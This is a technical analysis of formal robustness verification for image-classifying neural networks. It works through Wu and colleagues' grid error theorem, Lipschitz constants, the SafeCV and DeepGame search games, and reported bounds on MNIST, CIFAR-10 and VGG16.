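A step of one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. On MNIST it gives an error of about 1.54 under L1, 0.055 under L2 and 0.002 under L∞. These figures are on different scales, so they are not directly comparable.

Wu and colleagues exclude L0 from the theorem. An image whose pixel values all lie between grid values differs from every grid image in all n dimensions, so no grid image is close to it under L0, however small τ is.

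The step must also satisfy the theorem's condition. Wu and colleagues report no Lipschitz constants for their networks, so the numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose that the margin is at least 0.9 at every grid picture of an MNIST digit and that H is 10 under L2. The condition becomes

28τ ≤ 2 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.18

so τ can be at most about 0.0064, or 1.6 grey levels. The error bound at that step is 14τ = 0.09.

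With the same numbers, the formula g/H shows without a grid that the class stays the same within 0.09 of the original. The two values agree because the theorem's condition, applied to the original picture, is exactly r ≤ g/H. A grid therefore improves on this bound only if the margins stay high farther out. They must be high at every grid point, because the lowest margin limits the step. If the lowest margin were 0.1 instead of 0.9, τ could be at most 0.0007, less than a fifth of a grey level.

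Steps that small fall between the grey levels of an ordinary image file. If only stored images matter, a grid with steps of one grey level reaches all of them, as with DLV, and FMSR is exact without a Lipschitz constant. The theorem is useful for inputs between the grey levels, which can arise when software rescales or averages an image before passing it to the network.

### The 2018 version and the number of dimensions

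The 2018 conference version by Wicker and colleagues already had the grid and the misclassification aggregator, but it used a radius of τ/2 in L1. By their Theorem 3, a ball contains no adversarial example if every grid picture is an aggregator for that radius and none is an adversarial example.

The proof needs the small L1 balls to cover the whole region. They do so only in one dimension, although the appendix says that coverage follows from the definitions. The centre of a grid cell differs from each corner by τ/2 in every dimension, so its L1 distance from the nearest grid picture is nτ/2. In two dimensions, the balls are diamonds that cover half the area. In n dimensions, each ball has volume τⁿ/n! and each cell has volume τⁿ, so the balls cover 1/n! of the space. This fraction is about 4% for the four pixels of the toy picture. For MNIST it is 1/784!, and 784! has 1,931 digits.

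Theorem 3 can fail for an image with two pixels. With τ = 0.2, the centre of a grid cell is at an L1 distance of 0.2 from all four corners, but the balls around the corners have a radius of only 0.1. Suppose a network outputs B in a tiny region around that centre and A everywhere else. Every grid picture is then an aggregator with the right class, so Theorem 3 would imply that the ball is safe even though it contains adversarial examples.

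Wicker and colleagues mention that another distance may replace L1 if its balls cover the region. L∞ balls of radius τ/2 would cover it, apart from the edge problem described above, but the theorem would then need a Lipschitz constant for L∞, which can be up to n times the constant for L1. The journal version keeps the user's chosen distance and enlarges the radius to ½d(k, τ). Under L1 this also introduces a factor of n, so on MNIST the step has to be 784 times smaller than a condition on τ alone would suggest.

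The two versions also measure confidence differently. The 2018 condition is τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ, where ℓ is a single number for the whole network. Wicker and colleagues define ℓ by taking every pair of pictures that the network puts in different classes and finding the smallest change in confidence in the first picture's class. If pixels can take any value between 0 and 1, two pictures on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and so can their confidences. The smallest change is therefore zero, and no positive step meets the condition. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, which would normally give a positive number but not a valid lower bound for all other pictures. The journal version avoids the problem by measuring the margin separately at each grid picture.

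### Which balls satisfy the hypothesis

The journal theorem requires a sufficient margin at every grid picture in the ball, including those near a class boundary, where margins are small. Wu and colleagues do not discuss whether a ball that contains an adversarial example can ever meet this condition. The following argument is an independent derivation from their definitions, not a published result.

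Suppose the ball contains an adversarial example β. The straight line from the original picture α to β stays inside the ball. Confidence changes continuously along the line, so at some point x the original class ties with another class for the highest confidence. Some grid picture p lies within r of x.

Let m be the class of p. At least one of the classes that tie at x differs from m; call it t. At x, the confidence in m is no higher than the confidence in t. Between x and p, the difference between these two confidences can change by at most (ħ(m) + ħ(t)) · r. The margin at p is therefore at most (ħ(m) + ħ(t)) · r, which is no more than Hr. The theorem requires a margin of at least Hr at p, so the margin must be exactly Hr.

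This borderline case requires the confidences to change at the maximum rate all the way from x to p. It also requires x to be at least r away from every grid picture. Under L1 and L2, only the centre of a cell is that far from the grid. Isolated points cannot separate one class from another in two or more dimensions, so the only possible exception is a tie at a single point. Under L∞, a class boundary could run exactly halfway between two grid values. Even this is impossible if the constants are not tight, and in practice they usually aren't.

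For L1 and L2, the same conclusion follows without Lipschitz constants. On MNIST under L2, an aggregator has a radius of 14τ, while a grid picture that differs by one step in one pixel is only τ away. If every grid picture is an aggregator, the original picture's neighbours must share its class, and so must their neighbours, until the argument covers the whole grid and everything around it. The argument fails for L∞, where an aggregator's radius is τ/2 and does not reach the next grid picture.

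In the toy example with τ = 0.1 under L∞, H is 2, so the condition requires a margin of at least 0.1. One step on all four pixels leaves a margin of 0.0997 for A, and two steps give 0.0997 for B, so the condition fails on both sides of the boundary. The error bound is correct here, since 0.2 − 0.05 is exactly the MSR of 0.15, but the theorem does not prove it. A smaller step does not help if the ball still crosses the boundary, because the values of s on the grid are τ apart and some grid picture therefore has a value within τ/2 of zero. Its margin is at most τ/4, while the condition requires τ.

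Apart from the borderline case, the theorem therefore applies only to balls with no adversarial examples. In such a ball, both FMSR and the MSR are just above d, so there is no error to bound. The theorem then tests pointwise robustness, because the ball is safe if the condition holds at every grid picture. One can enlarge the ball until the condition fails and use the last radius that passed as a lower bound on the MSR. The nearest adversarial example on the grid still gives an upper bound, but the theorem does not show that the two bounds lie within ½d(k, τ) of each other.

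The same Lipschitz argument proves a weaker result for balls that contain adversarial examples. If the network misclassifies a picture with a margin above Hr, it gives the same wrong class to every picture within r, including at least one on the grid. A full search of the grid that returns FMSR therefore rules out such errors at any distance less than FMSR − r, but it may miss errors with smaller margins. In the illustrative MNIST case, a step of one grey level makes r about 0.055 and Hr about 0.55. If the nearest adversarial example on the grid were at distance 1, the network could not make an error with a margin above 0.55 at any distance less than 0.945.

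As τ shrinks, the threshold Hr approaches zero. This supports Wu and colleagues' claim that their method can reach the exact MSR in the limit, but it does not give the error for a particular step.

### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

Wu and colleagues assume that a Lipschitz constant exists, but their method does not calculate it. They use a fixed step τ and refer readers to other tools for estimating the constant. Without a numerical value for the constant, nobody can check whether τ satisfies the theorem's condition.

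The proof needs an upper bound on the network's maximum rate of change. Comparing the network's outputs on pairs of pictures cannot establish one, because an untested pair may show a steeper change. At the original toy picture, for example, the confidence in A changes at a rate of about 0.458 under L2, below the true maximum of 0.5. Using 0.458 for both classes would falsely certify a radius of 0.291/0.915, or about 0.318, which is larger than the true MSR of 0.3.

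Multiplying together a bound for each layer's weights gives a valid upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Under L2, the bound for a layer's weights is their spectral norm, the largest factor by which they can stretch a change in their input. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the product of these norms as the simplest upper bound for a whole network.

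Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overestimate the constant of the whole network. In the toy network, the first layer can stretch a change by a factor of 2√2, and softmax can turn a change in the scores into a change in confidence up to √2/4 times as large. ReLU and the output layer each contribute a factor of 1, so the product is 1, twice the true constant of 1/2. The product is too large because it allows both middle units to pass on a change at the same time, although ReLU always sets one of them to zero. With this looser constant, the certified L2 radius falls from 0.291 to 0.146. If each of ten layers doubled the estimate, it would be 1,024 times too large. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) also warns that such products may be too loose to approximate the whole network's constant.

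A loose constant leaves the proof valid but increases the computation it requires. The largest permitted step is inversely proportional to H, so doubling H halves the step. In an L∞ ball that extends two steps in each direction, each pixel has five possible values, and halving the step raises that to nine. The toy picture's grid then grows from 625 pictures to 6,561, and an MNIST picture's grid becomes 1.8⁷⁸⁴ times larger, a factor with 201 digits. Wu and colleagues write that the number of grid points is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, but under their own condition a larger constant requires a finer grid, and therefore more points.

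Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the tight Lipschitz constant under L2 is NP-hard, even for a two-layer ReLU network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends this result to the other distances in the theorem. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that even approximating the constant is hard under L1 and L∞, though they also gave an exact method for both.

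*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, covers several compromises between speed and tightness, from statistical sampling to certified relaxations, which replace the exact problem with an easier one whose answer is a guaranteed upper limit. A local constant can also help, because the grid argument only compares pictures in or near the ball. The network may change more slowly there than elsewhere, and a smaller constant permits a larger step.

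Wu and colleagues describe their approach as mainly "black-box" because the search needs only the network's outputs and a Lipschitz constant, which may be loose. They contrast it with Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN, which need the network's architecture and weights. Yet they recommend those tools for estimating the constant, along with DeepGO, which Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) present in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. The black-box label fits the search for adversarial examples, which can produce valid upper bounds on the MSR from outputs alone. A valid lower bound also requires a sound Lipschitz constant, which someone with access to the weights has to supply.

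## The feature-guided game and the searches that solve it

The τ-grid around an input image usually contains too many images to test one by one, so the order of the search matters. SafeCV (Wicker et al.) and DeepGame (Wu et al.) both use a two-player game to set that order.

### Keypoints and the probability map

SafeCV uses the Scale Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT) to select which parts of an image to search. David Lowe introduced this algorithm in 1999, and it finds distinctive spots in an image without using a neural network. SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts, which removes fine detail and leaves the larger shapes, then halves the resolution and repeats. It computes the difference between each pair of successive blurred images. A pixel in one of these difference images becomes a keypoint if its value is higher than all its neighbours' values or lower than all of them, counting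 neighbours at the same level of blur and at the adjacent levels.

SafeCV uses four of the many numbers that SIFT returns for each keypoint: the two coordinates, the size and the response strength. The response strength reflects how persistently the keypoint stands out across levels of blur and resolution. SIFT uses only the picture, so the keypoints are the same whichever network is under test. Wicker and colleagues treat the keypoints as a reasonable stand-in for the parts of the picture that a person would notice.

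Keypoints alone may leave out much of the picture, so SafeCV spreads each one into a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the keypoint. The size of the keypoint sets the width of the bell. Its weight φᵢ is its share of the total response strength r:

φᵢ = rᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ

To choose a pixel, SafeCV draws a keypoint according to these weights, then draws a pixel from the Gaussian around that keypoint. Suppose an image has two keypoints far apart. The first has strength 3 and a size of two pixels, and the second has strength 1 and a size of four pixels, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The pixel at the centre of the first has a probability of about 0.75/(2π × 2²), or 3%, and the pixel at the centre of the second has a probability of about 0.25%. All the remaining pixels have some small probability, so the search can in principle reach any of them.

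This two-stage draw corresponds to a weighted sum of Gaussians, called a Gaussian mixture. The paper's formula has a product instead, which is probably a typo, because a product of Gaussians has a single peak.

Wicker and colleagues caution against assuming that a network relies on the same parts of a picture that SIFT selects. Their search therefore adjusts the weights as it learns which changes affect the network's output. They expect the search to work even from random starting weights, but more slowly.

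DeepGame can also use SIFT features, but Wu and colleagues offer a "grey-box" alternative that builds features from a saliency map, which records how sensitive the network's output is to each input dimension. The map depends on the network, so two networks can produce different features for the same image. Wu found that for some well-trained networks, background pixels mattered more than the main object in the centre. In such a case, a saliency map would direct the early search to the background, whereas SIFT might direct it to the object.

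### The rules and the players' aims

Play starts from the original picture. Player I picks a feature, and Player II picks one or more dimensions within it and moves them up or down by τ. The network classifies the new picture, and Player I chooses again. Play ends when the picture leaves the ball of radius d or the network outputs a wrong class (in the targeted version, the chosen target class). Both papers show that Player I can play optimally by looking only at the current picture, without remembering earlier moves or choosing at random.

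The players' aims differ between versions of the game. In SafeCV, Player I always wants an adversarial example close to the original image, and Player II may help, hinder or act at random. DeepGame removes the random option and reverses the roles, so Player II always wants a close adversarial example and Player I may help or hinder.

| Version | Player I, who picks the feature | Player II, who picks the change | Result of the best play |
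|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (both tools) | Wants a close adversarial example | Wants the same | Finite maximum safe radius (FMSR) |
| Adversarial (SafeCV) | Wants a close one | Wants a distant one | Distance that Player I can secure by choosing features alone |
| Random (SafeCV) | Wants a close one | Draws pixels from the map and a direction at random | Best average reward for Player I |
| Competitive (DeepGame) | Wants a distant one | Wants a close one | Finite feature robustness |

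In the cooperative version, the two players act as one searcher. They can reach every image on the τ-grid, so the division into features affects how quickly they find the nearest adversarial example but not its distance. In the competitive version, the division also affects the result.

The papers state that every infinite play could have stopped after finitely many moves. Their definitions do not ensure this, because Player II may raise a pixel, lower it again and repeat the two moves forever within the ball. Two players who both want a close adversarial example gain nothing from this repetition, but a search that has to explore every play must forbid reversing moves or limit their number. The calculations below assume that no move reverses an earlier one.

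### A play on the toy picture

Let the two rows of the toy picture be the features, let τ be 0.16, and measure distance by L2. As before, s is the top sum minus the bottom sum, and the network outputs A when s is positive. One cooperative play runs as follows.

| Move | Player I | Player II | s | Class | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.60 | A | 0 |
| 1 | Top row | 0.80 → 0.64 | 0.44 | A | 0.160 |
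| 2 | Bottom row | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.28 | A | 0.226 |
| 3 | Top row | 0.50 → 0.34 | 0.12 | A | 0.277 |
| 4 | Bottom row | 0.30 → 0.46 | −0.04 | B | 0.320 |

Each step of one pixel lowers s by at most 0.16, so changing the class takes at least four steps. Spreading them over all four pixels gives the shortest L2 distance, so FMSR is 0.32, slightly above the true maximum safe radius (MSR) of 0.3. A play that takes all four steps on the first pixel lowers it from 0.80 to 0.16 and also reaches class B, but at a distance of 0.64. The players need a way to prefer the shorter play without trying every possibility.

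### Monte Carlo tree search and upper bounds

The possible plays form a tree with the original picture at its root. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds part of this tree and uses random plays to judge which branches to explore further. SafeCV repeats four steps.

**Selection.** Starting at the root, the search moves from node to node until it reaches a leaf, a node whose children are not yet in the tree. At each node, it compares the children by a score called the upper confidence bound:

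mean reward of the child + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

Here n is the number of visits to the parent and nⱼ the number of visits to the child. The reward of a play is 1 divided by its final distance, so closer adversarial examples give higher rewards. Suppose the parent has had 20 visits. One child has had 16 visits with a mean reward of 2.0, and another has had 4 with a mean of 1.5. Their scores are 2.61 and 2.72, so the second child scores higher despite its lower mean, because it has had fewer visits.

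**Expansion.** The search adds the leaf's children to the tree.

**Simulation.** From each new child, the search plays at random until the game ends. In SafeCV's experiments, Player I draws keypoints in proportion to their response strength, and Player II draws pixels from the map. On the toy picture, the reward is 1/0.32 = 3.13 for the four-pixel play and 1/0.64 = 1.56 for the play that changes only the first pixel.

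During backpropagation, the search adds the reward to the total of every node on the path back to the root and increases each node's visit count by one. Later selections use the updated mean rewards.

After a set amount of search, SafeCV makes an actual move by choosing a child as the new root. It chooses the child with the highest mean reward in the cooperative version, the worst child when Player II is adversarial, and a child drawn from the map when Player II is random.

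Choosing branches by their mean works poorly when good plays are rare. A branch that contains the nearest adversarial example may also contain hundreds of distant ones, which lower its mean, and SafeCV may then move away from it. The version of MCTS that Wu and colleagues use in DeepGame stores at every node the best image found so far below it and returns the one stored at the original root, so it can report a single close adversarial example even if the rest of the branch is poor.

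DeepGame also changes the selection step. It records distances instead of their inverses, and gives each child the weight

d · nⱼ / rⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where rⱼ is the sum of the distances from the plays through that child. It then draws a child at random in proportion to these weights. With d = 1 and mean distances of 1/2 and 2/3, the two children in the earlier example again have weights of 2.61 and 2.72, so DeepGame selects the first with a probability of 49% and the second with 51%.

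None of these choices affects whether the result is a valid upper bound on the MSR, because any genuine adversarial example gives one, but a poor map, misleading means or bad luck can make the bound loose. The bound never gets looser as the search continues. Wu describes the improvement as gradual but strict, though in practice the bound may stay the same for many iterations. If a play leaves the ball without reaching a wrong class, its final distance is above d and gives no upper bound on the true distance to an adversarial example.

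Wicker and colleagues simplified Player II's moves for their experiments. Each move sets one pixel to its lowest or highest possible value instead of changing it by τ. This suits L0, which doesn't depend on the size of a change, but under L2 it can miss much closer adversarial examples. On the toy picture, the closest example these moves can reach raises the pixel at 0.4 to 1. The result is a tie, which counts as class B, at a distance of 0.6, twice the MSR.

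### Admissible A* and lower bounds

Random plays cannot show that no closer adversarial example exists. For lower bounds on the MSR, Wu and colleagues use A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes. A* keeps an estimate for every leaf of the tree and always expands the leaf with the lowest one. The estimate for a picture α′ has two parts:

‖α′ − α‖ + g(α′)/H

The first part is the distance from the original image so far. The second part, the heuristic, is the safe distance from the previous section (the margin divided by H), calculated at α′. If the Lipschitz constant is sound, the heuristic never exceeds the remaining distance.

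An estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true final distance. With admissible estimates, A* cannot return a more distant adversarial example before the nearest one on the grid, because every unfinished route to the nearest one has an estimate no higher than that route's final distance. Wu adds that with an inadmissible heuristic, A* gives an upper bound instead of a lower one.

DeepGame also obtains lower bounds before it finds an adversarial example. It expands the tree one level at a time. Wu and colleagues state that all nodes at the same depth are equally far from the original image, and they take that distance as the current lower bound once the search has fully explored that depth.

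The method thus relies on depth determining distance and on the estimate being admissible. Both claims hold for L1 but fail for L2. The calculations that follow are an independent check based on the papers' definitions and do not appear in the papers.

Two steps give an L2 distance of 2τ if they change the same pixel and √2 · τ if they change different pixels. At depth t, the distance ranges from √t · τ, when every step changes a new pixel, to t · τ, when every step changes the same one. At depth 100, the largest distance is ten times the smallest.

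In the toy picture, this can produce a false bound. No play of three steps changes the class, so the search can explore depth 3 completely without finding an adversarial example. A bound of 3τ = 0.48 for this depth would exceed both FMSR, which is 0.32, and the MSR. The smallest distance at that depth, √3 · τ = 0.277, is a valid bound. A slightly larger bound is also valid, because once the search has fully explored depth t, any adversarial example it has not found needs at least t + 1 steps and so lies at least √(t + 1) · τ away. After depth 3, this gives 2τ = 0.32, which equals FMSR.

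Under L1, each step adds τ to the distance, whichever pixel it changes, so depth t corresponds to a distance of t · τ. The exception is a step that would take a pixel below 0 or above 1, which adds less than τ because DeepGame stops the pixel at the limit. Under L∞, depth is a poor measure of distance. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by one step reaches depth 784 but a distance of only τ.

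These depth bounds apply only to images on the grid. Turning a depth bound into a lower bound on the MSR also requires the grid error from the previous section and the conditions under which that error holds.

Wu's proof shows only that the heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance. Under L2, the distance so far plus the remaining distance is more than the final distance from the start, unless the route is a straight line. For example, someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north has walked 7 km but is 5 km from the start.

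Applying the formula to the four-move play on the toy picture gives the following estimates. H is 1/2 under L1 and 1 under L2.

| Steps taken | Margin | Estimate under L1 | Estimate under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.291 | 0.583 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 0.217 | 0.593 | 0.377 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.598 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.600 | 0.337 |
| True final distance | | 0.640 | 0.320 |

The L1 estimates stay below the final distance throughout. Under L2, the estimate is too high after one step, at 0.377 against a final distance of 0.320. The Lipschitz constants are exact, so better constants would not remove this error. Looser constants would lower the estimate and could hide the error.

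A* still finds the nearest adversarial example here, because the next nearest one on the grid is at 0.392 and no route to it has a lower estimate. A different network could have a more distant adversarial example whose route has lower estimates throughout, and A* would return that one first. Its distance would be an upper bound, but not a lower bound.

A small change repairs the estimate. If no move reverses an earlier one, the final L2 distance is at least

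√(‖α′ − α‖² + (g(α′)/H)²)

On the toy picture, this gives 0.269, 0.266 and 0.284 after one, two and three steps, all below 0.320. Under L∞, the larger of the two parts is a valid estimate. Both replacements are lower than the original sum, so A* would usually have to explore more of the tree before finishing.

### Feature robustness

The MSR allows changes anywhere in the picture. Wu and colleagues introduced feature robustness to measure how much an attacker must change the picture when an opponent decides where changes are allowed. Player I picks the feature that will make the attack hardest, Player II picks the change within it that keeps the total change smallest, and they repeat this until the class changes. Feature robustness is never smaller than the MSR, because the opponent can only restrict the attack. The two are equal when a single feature covers the whole picture.

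The cat picture from the introduction illustrates a simpler version, in which the opponent picks one feature for the whole attack. The picture's MSR under L0 is 2, and the radii when only the sky, trees, cat or grass may change are 3, 4, 3 and 5, respectively. The opponent picks the grass, so the feature robustness is 5. In the full game, Player I may switch features between moves but can also keep choosing the grass, so the value is at least 5.

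Wu uses these numbers to distinguish three situations, with a ball of radius d and an attacker who may change up to d′ pixels:

- If d = 4, no adversarial example inside the ball changes only the grass. The feature robustness is set just above 4, and the grass counts as a robust feature.
- If d = 10 and d′ = 7, the attacker can succeed within any of the four features, so restricting the attack to one of them does not help.
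- If d = 10 and d′ = 4, the attacker can succeed in the sky, the trees or the cat, but not in the grass. Wu calls the existence of adversarial examples "controllable" in this case.

"Controllable" has a narrow meaning here, since a defender can rarely confine dirt or an attacker's changes to the grass, and someone who can change any two pixels can still fool the network. The measure is more useful for comparing parts of an image. If the network's classification withstands large changes to a traffic sign but not to the trees behind it, the network is probably relying on the wrong evidence.

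The result also depends on how the tool divides the picture into features. In the toy example, Player I does best by choosing the same row every time. Player II must then move both pixels in that row by two steps, which gives an L2 distance of √8 × 0.16 = 0.453, compared with an FMSR of 0.32. If each pixel were a separate feature, Player I could always choose the pixel at 0.5. Even lowering that pixel to 0 leaves s at 0.1, and the network still outputs A. The feature robustness would then be just above d, however large the ball. A feature robustness value therefore has little meaning unless the features are specified, and SIFT and a saliency map can give different values for the same network and picture.

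The definition also doesn't match the game, because it adds up the lengths of successive moves, while the game's score is the direct distance between the last picture and the original. The two measures agree under L1 when no move reverses another, but they can differ under L2, for the same reason that the A* estimate fails.

### Alpha-Beta Pruning

A* assumes that both players want the shortest route, so it does not suit a game with an opponent. For feature robustness, Wu and colleagues use Alpha-Beta Pruning, a method familiar from chess programs. The search takes the highest value among the available features at each of Player I's positions, and the lowest value among the available changes at each of Player II's. It skips branches that cannot affect the choice higher up.

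In the simpler version of the game on the cat picture, suppose the search examines the grass first and finds a value of 5. It then turns to the trees and finds that Player II can succeed there with 4 changes. Player I already prefers the grass, so the search drops the trees without checking whether Player II has an even better reply. It can drop the sky and the cat as soon as it finds a reply of 5 or less in each. A different order would give the same answer but could take more work. If the search had started with the sky, which has a value of 3, it would have had to examine every reply in the trees to learn that none is below 4. The text of Wu's thesis describes this test for skipping branches, but the pseudocode omits it and evaluates every branch.

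If the search stops at a fixed depth, it produces a lower bound. It scores each unfinished play by its current distance from the original. If no move reverses an earlier one, that distance cannot shrink later, so it is no larger than the play's final distance. The maxima and minima that the search takes over these distances therefore cannot exceed the true result. On the toy picture, stopping after two single-pixel steps under L2 gives √2 × 0.16 = 0.226, a correct but loose lower bound on 0.453.

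DeepGame also uses MCTS for upper bounds on feature robustness. Player II's nodes keep the closest image found below them, while Player I's nodes keep the most distant of their children's stored images. The argument that made MCTS safe for the MSR does not apply here, which again follows from the definitions and is not in the papers. Both players act at random during a simulation, so Player I may pick features that a real opponent would avoid.

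On the toy picture, random plays that begin with the top row and random plays that begin with the bottom row can both end at the adversarial example at 0.32. The root then stores 0.32 as an upper bound, which is too low because the feature robustness is 0.453. Further exploration would correct this, because the tree would eventually include the moves that a determined opponent would make. Until then, the estimate may be above or below the true value.

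### Full exploration and early stopping

The papers use "convergence" in two senses. The first is a mathematical guarantee about a complete search. If the game is finite and MCTS explores the whole tree, the best image it finds in the cooperative version is the nearest adversarial example on the grid. If it finds no adversarial example, then no grid point in the ball is adversarial. For real images the tree is much too large to explore fully, as Wicker and colleagues acknowledge.

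They therefore stop the search early, when its best adversarial example has not improved for ⌈1/ε⌉ iterations, and call this rule 1/ε-convergence. They used values such as 0.1 and 0.05 for ε, which mean 10 and 20 iterations without improvement.

This rule saves time but gives no guarantee about the unvisited part of the tree. Suppose each iteration has a 1% chance of finding a closer adversarial example. The probability that 20 independent iterations all miss it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the program would usually stop too soon. A smaller ε makes this less likely, but no fixed value rules it out, because the nearest adversarial example may lie in a branch the search almost never selects.

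Wicker and colleagues write that the network is safe when the algorithm cannot find adversarial examples, because MCTS approaches the optimal strategy in the limit. This conclusion requires a search of the whole tree, and extending it to images between the grid points also requires the Lipschitz condition. A run that stops under the 1/ε rule without finding an adversarial example does not establish that the network is safe, either at the grid points or between them.

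## Measured bounds and scaling

DLV and DeepGame both stopped long before they had searched the whole region around a real image, so a published result means little without the share of that region that was searched.

### DLV on digits, small photographs and street signs

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a MacBook Pro with 8 GB of memory. They tested it on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, and on VGG16, a 16-layer network from the 2014 ImageNet competition. The search started in the first hidden layer for the two smaller networks and in the second for VGG16.

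| Network | Parameters | Values DLV could change | Verdict | Time to find an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600,810 | Up to 40 of 21,632 (0.18%) | Safe | |
| MNIST | 600,810 | Up to 150 of 21,632 (0.69%) | Unsafe for most digits | Up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,250,858 | Up to 125 | Safe | |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,250,858 | Up to 145 | Unsafe ("truck") | |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,250,858 | Up to 500 | Unsafe for 16 pictures shown | Seconds to 20 minutes |
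| VGG16, first street sign | 138,357,544 | 6,346 of 3,211,264 (0.20%) | Unsafe ("bird house") | Not reported |
| VGG16, second street sign | 138,357,544 | Up to 20,000 of 3,211,264 (0.62%) | Safe | |

For most of the MNIST digits, DLV found a class change after altering at most 100 values in the first hidden layer, and for some it needed fewer than 30. With a limit of 40 values, it found no class change in any layer for some images and reported every layer safe. Huang and colleagues do not give the number of images. Since most digits change class within 100 alterations, a "safe" verdict at 40 depends heavily on the limit the user sets.

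The search was not exhaustive even within those 40 values, because it took them in groups of five. This gives 1,944 combinations in the first layer, compared with about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ for all 40 together.

Huang and colleagues raised the limit for a single CIFAR-10 picture from 25 to 145 in steps of 20. DLV reported the picture safe up to 125, but at 145 the network labelled it a truck. This reading assumes that the first of the eight images they describe is the original, since they list only seven settings. Raising the limit enlarges the region, so the failure at 145 does not contradict the earlier results.

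With a limit of 500, DLV produced the 16 misclassified pictures in the table. Huang and colleagues describe the changes as recognisable to people, so the pictures fall outside the region of indistinguishable images that their theory assumes. They also ran DLV on GTSRB, a German traffic-sign collection, with a limit of 1,000 values. One sign took seconds and another about 20 minutes.

VGG16 classified one street sign as a "bird house" after DLV made 6,346 changes to the image, but DLV found no class change for another sign with up to 20,000 changes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the second sign needs more complex changes involving more values. DLV also found changes that made the network classify dogs as a similar breed, for example a Great Pyrenees as a kuvasz.

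### What "scales to VGG16" means

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, which shares authors with the DLV paper, says that DLV has high complexity but "scales to work with state-of-the-art networks such as VGG16". Wu and colleagues repeat the claim. The claim is true in the sense that DLV could load a network with 138 million parameters and find some adversarial examples.

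The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard this search is. A larger network makes each test slower, but the number of tests depends on how many values DLV may change and how it groups them.

For the second street sign, the 20,000 values form 4,000 groups of five, with 972,000 combinations in total. Changing all 20,000 together would give 3²⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 9,543 digits. The other 3,191,264 values in the layer, over 99% of them, stayed fixed. The result covers only the second layer and does not give a distance within which the photograph itself is safe.

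Huang and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion, where they write that verification is exponential in the number of features and has "prohibitive complexity for larger images". DLV therefore scaled to VGG16 for finding adversarial examples, but it did not prove pointwise robustness for an ImageNet photograph. Later work also applied verifiers to VGG16. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) reports proofs for very small changes around one attacked photograph in about a minute, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) set problems that ranged from changing one pixel to all 150,528 input values.

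### DeepGame's bounds on a handwritten 4

DeepGame measures distance in the image itself, so its results are easier to interpret. Wu ran the experiments on a Linux server with GPUs. The networks had four convolutional and three fully connected layers and were much smaller than VGG16. Their listed layer sizes imply about 312,000 parameters for MNIST and 1.15 million for CIFAR-10, if the convolutional layers use no padding. The MNIST network classified 99.36% of test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network 78.30%.

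The main example is an MNIST image of a 4. Wu and colleagues report that, after a few iterations, its maximum safe radius (MSR) under L2 has an upper bound of 2.84 and a lower bound of 0.012. The upper bound is about 237 times the lower one.

A distance of 2.84 is about the same as changing eight pixels from black to white, or all 784 pixels by 26 grey levels each. A distance of 0.012 is about the same as changing one pixel by three grey levels, or all of them by a tenth of a level each. If both bounds are valid, the change needed to reach the nearest adversarial example could be anywhere from unnoticeable to plainly visible.

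In this run, the upper bound fell and the lower bound rose, but they remained far apart. Wu and colleagues present the run as evidence that the bounds converge. Each iteration of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which produces the upper bound, typically took minutes. An iteration of A*, which produces the lower bound, took minutes at first and could take hours once the tree had grown. The bounds moved in the same directions in a second run, on a "keep right" sign from GTSRB, but Wu and colleagues give no values for them in the text.

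### Whether 0.012 covers pictures off the grid

Wu and colleagues' algorithm bounds the finite maximum safe radius (FMSR), which is based only on adversarial examples on the τ-grid. They nevertheless describe 0.012 as a radius of "absolute safety", which would make it a lower bound on the MSR.

Their error-bound theorem converts this into a bound on the MSR by subtracting the grid error of 14τ. With steps of one grey level, that error is more than four times the original bound, so the converted bound would be negative. It is positive only if τ is less than 0.00086, about a fifth of a grey level.

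Wu and colleagues report neither τ nor a Lipschitz constant for this run, and Wu's thesis describes it the same way. It is therefore unclear from the published work whether 0.012 applies to all images or only to those on the grid.

The papers do not state the following, which is a reconstruction from the number itself. Three grey levels on the 0-to-1 scale are 3/255, or 0.0118, which rounds to 0.012. If τ was one grey level, an exhaustive search within that distance would have to include every image in which nine pixels change by one level each. There are more than 10²⁰ of these, far too many to test.

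DeepGame might instead have completed three levels of the tree and counted each as a distance of τ, but under L2 a complete search to depth 3 supports a bound of only 2τ (0.0078) on FMSR.

A larger τ could also produce a distance of 0.012, because DeepGame shortens any step that would take a pixel past black or white.

A Lipschitz constant could have proved a safe radius more directly. With a margin g close to 1 and a combined Lipschitz constant H of at most about 83, g/H would give a guaranteed safe radius of about 0.012, both on and off the grid.

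### Feature robustness of a ship and a speed-limit sign

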